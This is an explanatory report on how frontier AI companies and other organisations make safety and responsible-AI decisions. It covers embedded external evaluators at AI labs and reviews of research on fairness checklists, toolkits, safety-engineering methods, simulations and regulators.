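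The visit to OpenAI shows how much reviewers still depend on the company they are reviewing. The evaluators had to ask how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved limited. There was so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents. These were often unreliable, so the evaluators also had to judge how far to trust the agents' output.

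In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too. The value of these promises will depend on their terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that most outside assessments use only public information and products. When developers give assessors non-public information, they typically use individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of those assessments.

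### Could an evaluator watch a judgment being made?

Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could interview the staff who build and run safety systems, attend relevant meetings, and read internal messages and incident reports. This would give evaluators nearly all the access an ethnographer asks for. An open-ended arrangement would also last longer than the 12-week study of a development team or METR's three weeks at Anthropic.

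Some of the judgments an evaluator could see are small, everyday ones. The proposed minimum includes checking whether staff properly review the warnings from a monitoring system. Suppose the system flags 200 pieces of agent activity in a day, and a reviewer dismisses 190 as harmless. An evaluator could reread a random 50 of the 190 to check whether the reviewer's decisions were sound. If ten of the dismissed cases were serious, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one. To learn how the reviewer made her decisions, the evaluator would have to sit beside her and ask why one strange sequence of commands worried her and another did not.

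Release decisions fall outside the three areas that Charnock and colleagues recommend as a minimum, although they want assessments to expand later. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how a company makes safety decisions, with access to staff and to the records of its governing bodies, and to check both against the company's stated policies. The records would show what a committee approved and when, but to learn whether its members had made up their minds before the results arrived, an auditor would have to be there or ask them soon afterwards.

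Observing safety decisions as they are made is difficult to arrange, partly because of the safeguards that make embedded assessment acceptable to companies. To protect trade secrets, a company may supervise evaluators, keep them away from operations outside the agreed scope, and have lawyers review their notes. Companies also worry about legal risk. Charnock and colleagues mention that an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A lawyer aware of that case might advise executives not to discuss a model's dangers in front of someone who is taking notes, or to hold the frank conversation before the official meeting. The evaluator would then attend the meeting without seeing how the decision was made.

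Charnock and colleagues expect that staff may tell evaluators things in informal conversation that they would not put through official channels, possibly including concerns they have never raised with management. They present this as a risk to the company's secrets, but it is also the main reason to expect that embedded evaluators could learn something about judgment that documents leave out. Reporting what they learned would be delicate, because in a team of five, readers inside the company would quickly guess who had doubted the biology results.

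Evaluators also have a different job from ethnographers. METR's evaluator at Anthropic was trying to break a monitoring system to find flaws that the company could fix, and did not need to know how the engineers had convinced themselves that the system worked. An evaluator who did want to know could collect that evidence with little effort. Each participant in a release meeting would write down their conclusion and main reason beforehand, in two or three sentences, and the evaluator would then compare these notes with the official record. But a company whose staff avoid documenting decisions for fear of liability would have to agree to create a written list of who disagreed, and why, on the day it released the model.

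## Do checklists and review steps change how people decide?

Companies often try to improve informal decisions by adding procedures, such as a checklist, a software tool that measures bias, or a review before launch. Researchers have asked practitioners what they expect from these procedures and watched a few of them try some, but have rarely measured whether the procedures changed anyone's decisions. Because most of this work concerns fairness (whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others) and not dangerous capabilities, it is better evidence of how people respond to procedures in general than of how a frontier laboratory would respond.

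### Permission to raise a concern

For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues wrote a fairness checklist with help from 48 practitioners at 12 technology companies. They interviewed 14 people and showed them a surgical checklist as an example. They then ran workshops in which 38 people marked the items on a draft as easy or difficult and suggested changes. In the second round, participants also reacted to storyboards, short picture stories about teams using a checklist well or badly.

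The finished checklist covers six stages, from imagining a system to monitoring it after release. Most items are prompts for discussion, such as an instruction for teams to "scrutinize" their plans for possible harm to different groups. The researchers deliberately included no thresholds.

Participants said fairness work depended on individuals who happened to care about it. One had to be "this annoying squeaky wheel" because the process had no step where anyone was supposed to object. Others worried about their careers. They hoped a checklist would let people raise concerns they already had without looking like troublemakers, since the question would be on everyone's list.

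One participant described a company that introduced a checklist for accessibility, which means making software usable by people with disabilities. Afterward, one person's request was enough to trigger a review, and teams that had once shipped products with accessibility problems held them back. This is a rare account of a changed decision, but it is one person's memory, and the checklist may not have been the cause, since the company had also started to treat accessibility as a reason to stop a launch. Another participant said it "was magic" when a chief technology officer told staff to think about ethics, because the message came from someone in authority.

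Madaio and colleagues cite studies in which nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after hospitals introduced surgical checklists, and surgeons were more likely to listen. But many items on surgical checklists have a known answer, such as whether this is the right patient. The researchers think structural engineering is a closer comparison to AI, because engineers use checklists to make sure the right people have met and discussed the risks. The researchers found few studies of how well those checklists work.

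### Starting a conversation

In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how teams would adapt the same checklist. They interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations for about an hour each and asked them to change the checklist to suit their own work while thinking aloud. Three had already used it and a fourth had used a different AI ethics checklist. The other nine had to imagine how their teams would use one.

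The fourth person, a data science manager who worked on health projects, gave the most useful account. The manager's team discussed its ethics checklist at the start of a project, sometimes in a half-day kickoff meeting. If someone later questioned why a model included race or gender, the team could refer back to that discussion, where it had agreed that it needed the information to measure whether the model affected groups differently.

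Practitioners who haven't had that discussion may do the opposite. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, gave 11 industry practitioners data on about 650 Portuguese school pupils and asked them to build a model to help teachers allocate tutoring. Nine assumed that sex was a sensitive feature. Seven participants tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive features, and none of the seven considered whether the remaining columns might reveal the same information. A model can still pick up differences between girls and boys from those columns, and a team that has deleted the sex column can't check whether it did.

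All 11 had encountered fairness problems at work, so they weren't beginners. But one manager's recollection and one classroom-style task are too unlike each other to show that the kickoff discussion made the difference.

A solutions architect in the 2024 checklist study thought the main benefit was the awareness people gained from filling in a template a few times. If so, a checklist works partly as training, and its effect may be largest in the first few projects. The effect also depends on what people know. For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners and 24 people who develop training, across 16 organisations. The training tended to teach people to use toolkits and comply with company processes. Someone who has learned mainly how to complete a process may have little to say when a checklist item calls for a discussion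 of who might be harmed.

Some checklist items also gave people no clear action to take. One participant loved the question about who would gain or lose power because of a system, but expected colleagues to ask what they should do about it.

### Filling in the form afterwards

Participants in both checklist studies worried that teams would complete the items superficially. One compared the idea to software security, where people had ticked every item on a compliance list and assumed they were safe when "they were not good." Another warned that an item with a number attached would be easy to game. Researchers found a similar problem when they investigated a series of airline crashes in the 1980s. Pilots had skipped checklist items or bundled them together when they seemed redundant, and so missed critical actions.

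A team can also make its decision first and fill in the form later. If a team agrees on Monday to launch a product, its manager can truthfully tick "considered potential harms" on Thursday after ten minutes' thought, and the form will look the same as one that took the team a week. One participant in the 2024 study valued checklists because reviewers who joined late could be confident that some careful work had already been done. Here their confidence would be misplaced. Software that recorded the date of each tick would show that the decision came first, but not how carefully anyone had thought about the harms.

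No participant in either study described a specific case of this, so it is a plausible risk and not a documented practice. Nearly all participants in the 2024 study were unsure who should adapt the checklist, who should judge whether an item was finished, or who could stop a project based on the answer. A product manager wanted an adviser trained in responsible AI to read each completed form and say whether the project should go ahead. The data science manager feared that giving such decisions to a compliance officer would turn the checklist into "busywork".

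### Looking only at what the tool covers

Deng and colleagues gave participants about half an hour to explore two fairness toolkits, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn, which provide code for measuring and reducing bias in models. Seven participants had started with a regression model, which predicts a number such as a pupil's grade. Five of them switched to classification, which predicts a category such as pass or fail, because the toolkits supported it better. Only two people in the study objected to letting the tool determine the problem.

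This change can hide unfairness. Suppose grades run from 0 to 20, the pass mark is 10, and a model predicts boys' grades correctly but predicts an 8 for girls who will get a 3. A pass-or-fail check would miss this error because 3 and 8 are both fails, so the team would see it only by comparing grades. But if the school can tutor only the pupils with the lowest predictions, a boy who will get a 6 will get a place before a girl who will get a 3. Still, a pass-or-fail check would catch some kinds of unfairness, and a team that found the toolkit too awkward for its regression model might otherwise have run no check.

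Most participants also copied code from the toolkits' examples. They had limited time, but said they would look for a quick solution at work too. Deng and colleagues also surveyed practitioners online, and 56 completed at least one section. Of the 24 who answered the last question, 14 (58%) said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness.

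Earlier choices can narrow attention in the same way. Madaio and colleagues (2024) mention a team that adapted a documentation template for one dataset, then reused it for another that seemed similar. The template lacked sections that turned out to matter for the new dataset. The red teamers who worked from lists of banned terms were similarly limited, but by a choice someone outside the team had made.

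### Borrowing methods from safety engineering

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use more demanding procedures than a checklist. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) considers whether safety-engineering frameworks can be applied to responsible machine learning. Two widely used frameworks are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

In a typical FMEA, a team lists the ways each part of a system could fail. It rates each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it would be, how often it would happen and how hard it would be to catch, then multiplies the three ratings and deals with the highest-scoring failures first. The table shows invented ratings for a tool that summarises medical records.

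| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of catching it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary leaves out a drug allergy | 10 | 2 | 6 | 120 |
| The summary gets the patient's street name wrong | 2 | 9 | 7 | 126 |

If the team follows the procedure strictly, the street name comes first. Most people would see that this is absurd and start with the allergy. They could do so openly, by adding a rule that the most severe failures always come first, or quietly, by raising the allergy's frequency rating from 2 to 3, which increases its result to 180. The method still helped, because the team had to think of both failures and state its assumptions. But the team used its judgment to choose the ratings, and again to decide whether to believe the result.

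STPA starts with how a system is controlled rather than with its parts. The team maps who can act on the system and with what information, then asks how an action could be missing, wrong or too late. In the medical example, the team might find that complaints about missing allergies go to a support desk and never reach the person who can withdraw the tool. An FMEA that covered only the software would probably miss this. STPA could therefore expose the problem that participants in the checklist study described, where nobody knew who had the authority to stop a project, but somebody senior would still have to assign that authority.

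### A product launch as a game

Steven Kelts, who teaches at Princeton, and Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, used a simulation to examine decisions made under time pressure. *Leveling Up to Responsible AI Through Simulations* (Kelts and Sharma, Tech Policy Press, 2024) describes a session at Fordham Law School on 26 April 2024. Scholars, reporters, researchers and programmers played the staff of a phone company adding an AI assistant to its handsets. They took on unfamiliar jobs, so a lawyer might play an engineer.

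The game followed a series of short development cycles called sprints. Players had to decide whether to move training data off users' phones, what to do with health data once people began using the assistant to track their periods, and whether to let it search the web for medical information.

Discussion often stopped when somebody asserted expertise, especially on a legal question. Other players then assumed that the expert had covered everything and stopped looking for problems. Some regretted their silence when a problem appeared in a later sprint. Players also favoured whatever their assigned role in the game would reward, and they struggled to record fast-moving discussions.

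The session suggests that adding an expert to a review can reduce what everyone else contributes. In a real review, an engineer who noticed something odd in the transcripts might keep quiet after a specialist says a biology result is fine. One player proposed giving everybody a "keep debating" card to reopen a discussion, a small procedure that could address this problem.

However, this was a single event with no comparison group, and the organisers who described it didn't say how many people took part. They had previously argued that the usual methods of responsible AI don't suit fast development. The game was also easier than real work in some ways, because everyone was in the same room and the consequences of a decision showed up almost immediately.

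### New requirements and old routines

An organisation that adopts a new procedure already has its own ways of dividing up work. *Improvising Accountability* (Gagua, 2025) reports preliminary findings from about a year and a half of research inside a Dutch regulator that was developing AI systems for its inspections. The research focused on who took responsibility for making the systems understandable to the people concerned. Gagua interviewed 15 people, including data scientists, inspectors and managers, attended five meetings and read internal documents.

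Gagua suggests that existing routines may support, delay or distort new expectations about responsible AI. The paper doesn't sort its findings this way, but some of them fit. One manager said the team had thought the legal department was handling the risk documentation, while the legal department thought the team was. This routine division of labour could delay a new requirement indefinitely, because each side believes the work is under way.

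Another example looks more like distortion of a requirement. Data scientists who had to make a system explainable tried to build a tool with SHAP values, which show how much each factor raised or lowered a prediction. They had interpreted the requirement in a way that made sense to data scientists, then realised that most users didn't understand the values. A reviewer who checked only whether an explanation tool existed would have approved it.

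The 2024 checklist study has a better example of support. One participant wanted to add fairness questions to existing reviews because colleagues had "review fatigue" and would resist another form. Madaio and colleagues warn that adding fairness to a privacy review may lead people to treat it as a privacy matter. A reviewer might then ask whether the company may hold data on customers' ethnicity, but not whether its product works worse for some ethnic groups. Using an existing review could therefore help fairness questions get adopted but change how people understand them.

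When the Dutch regulator had no process, its staff improvised. One participant said they sometimes "had to go with what felt right" because somebody still had to decide. Gagua regards this as a sign of resilience and practical wisdom. Some of it may be, but the short paper doesn't report whether the improvised decisions turned out well.

### What researchers measured

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined how researchers test checklists, toolkits, workshop guides and similar aids. They searched in late 2022, found 243 candidates, and excluded 98 that were unavailable or didn't fit their definition. They chose 27 varied tools from the remaining 145, discussed in 37 publications.

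A review of 37 publications on evaluating responsible AI tools distinguishes usability from effectiveness. A fairness toolkit is usable if an engineer can easily get a bias score from it. It is effective if it causes the change its designers wanted, such as teams releasing fairer products than they would have without it. Most of the evaluations dealt with usability. Researchers commonly held workshops, worked through examples, or surveyed people who had tried a tool. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, and two of those studied it, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops.

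Many evaluations also had participants use a tool alone, much like the tutoring exercise. In one study, participants acted as the decision-maker for an imaginary team and reviewed a colleague's analysis in a notebook. This setup leaves out the manager with a deadline, who in practice may determine whether the analysis matters. An engineer who uses a toolkit well in such a study might still be unable to delay a launch.

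Berman and colleagues found that researchers usually wanted tools to fit practitioners' existing ways of working, even though these tools are built because existing ways of working aren't good enough. A tool that fits perfectly might change nothing. But *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) notes that practitioners may misuse tools that conflict with their workflows and incentives, or not use them at all.

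The sample was chosen for variety, so four out of 37 isn't an estimate of how often researchers study effectiveness in general. Companies may have private results, and the search ended before 2023. The newer studies of the adapted checklist, the simulation and the Dutch regulator didn't measure changes in decisions either. Much of the evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Michael Madaio led both checklist studies and the study of training, and helped write the scoping study. He and his colleagues are candid about the weaknesses of their checklist, but people who didn't design it might have asked different questions.

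### Better procedure or more discretion

One reading of these studies is that practitioners need better-designed procedures. Participants in the checklist studies wanted items they could adapt and fit into their existing workflow, and someone with the authority to act on the answers. Deng and colleagues suggest that toolkits could warn users about common mistakes, which might stop someone from deleting the sex column and considering the problem solved.

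The other reading is that no procedure can replace discretion, because people can't list in advance everything that might matter. One participant in the 2020 study thought that highly procedural processes produce "really procedural understandings of fairness". Gagua similarly questions whether formalising responsible AI makes organisations better at it.

Both readings go beyond the evidence. Staff at the Dutch regulator improvised where formal procedure was missing, which doesn't show that a good procedure would have failed. The participants who helped write a checklist hoped it would work, but their hope isn't evidence that it did. The readings are also partly compatible, because the 2020 checklist is a procedure that relies on discretion. It requires people to think about harms but doesn't specify an acceptable level.

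An experiment could help show whether better procedure or discretion matters more. Researchers could give many teams the same file on a fictional product with ten hidden problems, five of which a checklist covers. Some teams would use the checklist for an hour, others would discuss the file freely for an hour, and the rest would get no extra time. Each team would then decide whether to release the product, delay it or fix it first. If better procedure matters more, the checklist teams should find more of the five listed problems without missing more of the others, and an improved checklist should do better than a crude one. If discretion matters more, the teams that talked freely should find about as many of the listed problems as the checklist teams, and more of the unlisted ones.

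Testing this would take far more people than any of the studies so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of teams that hold back a flawed product, researchers would need about 97 teams in each of three groups, or roughly 290 in all. Testing individuals would be cheaper but would leave out the colleagues who defer to an expert or push for a launch.

A large company could test a new review on its own launches. It could choose half of its product teams at random to start using the review this quarter and have the rest start next quarter, then compare how many launches each group delayed or changed. The random choice matters because managers who already care about safety would probably volunteer first. The company would also have to track the problems that users reported after release, because a review could delay many launches without making the products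 safer.
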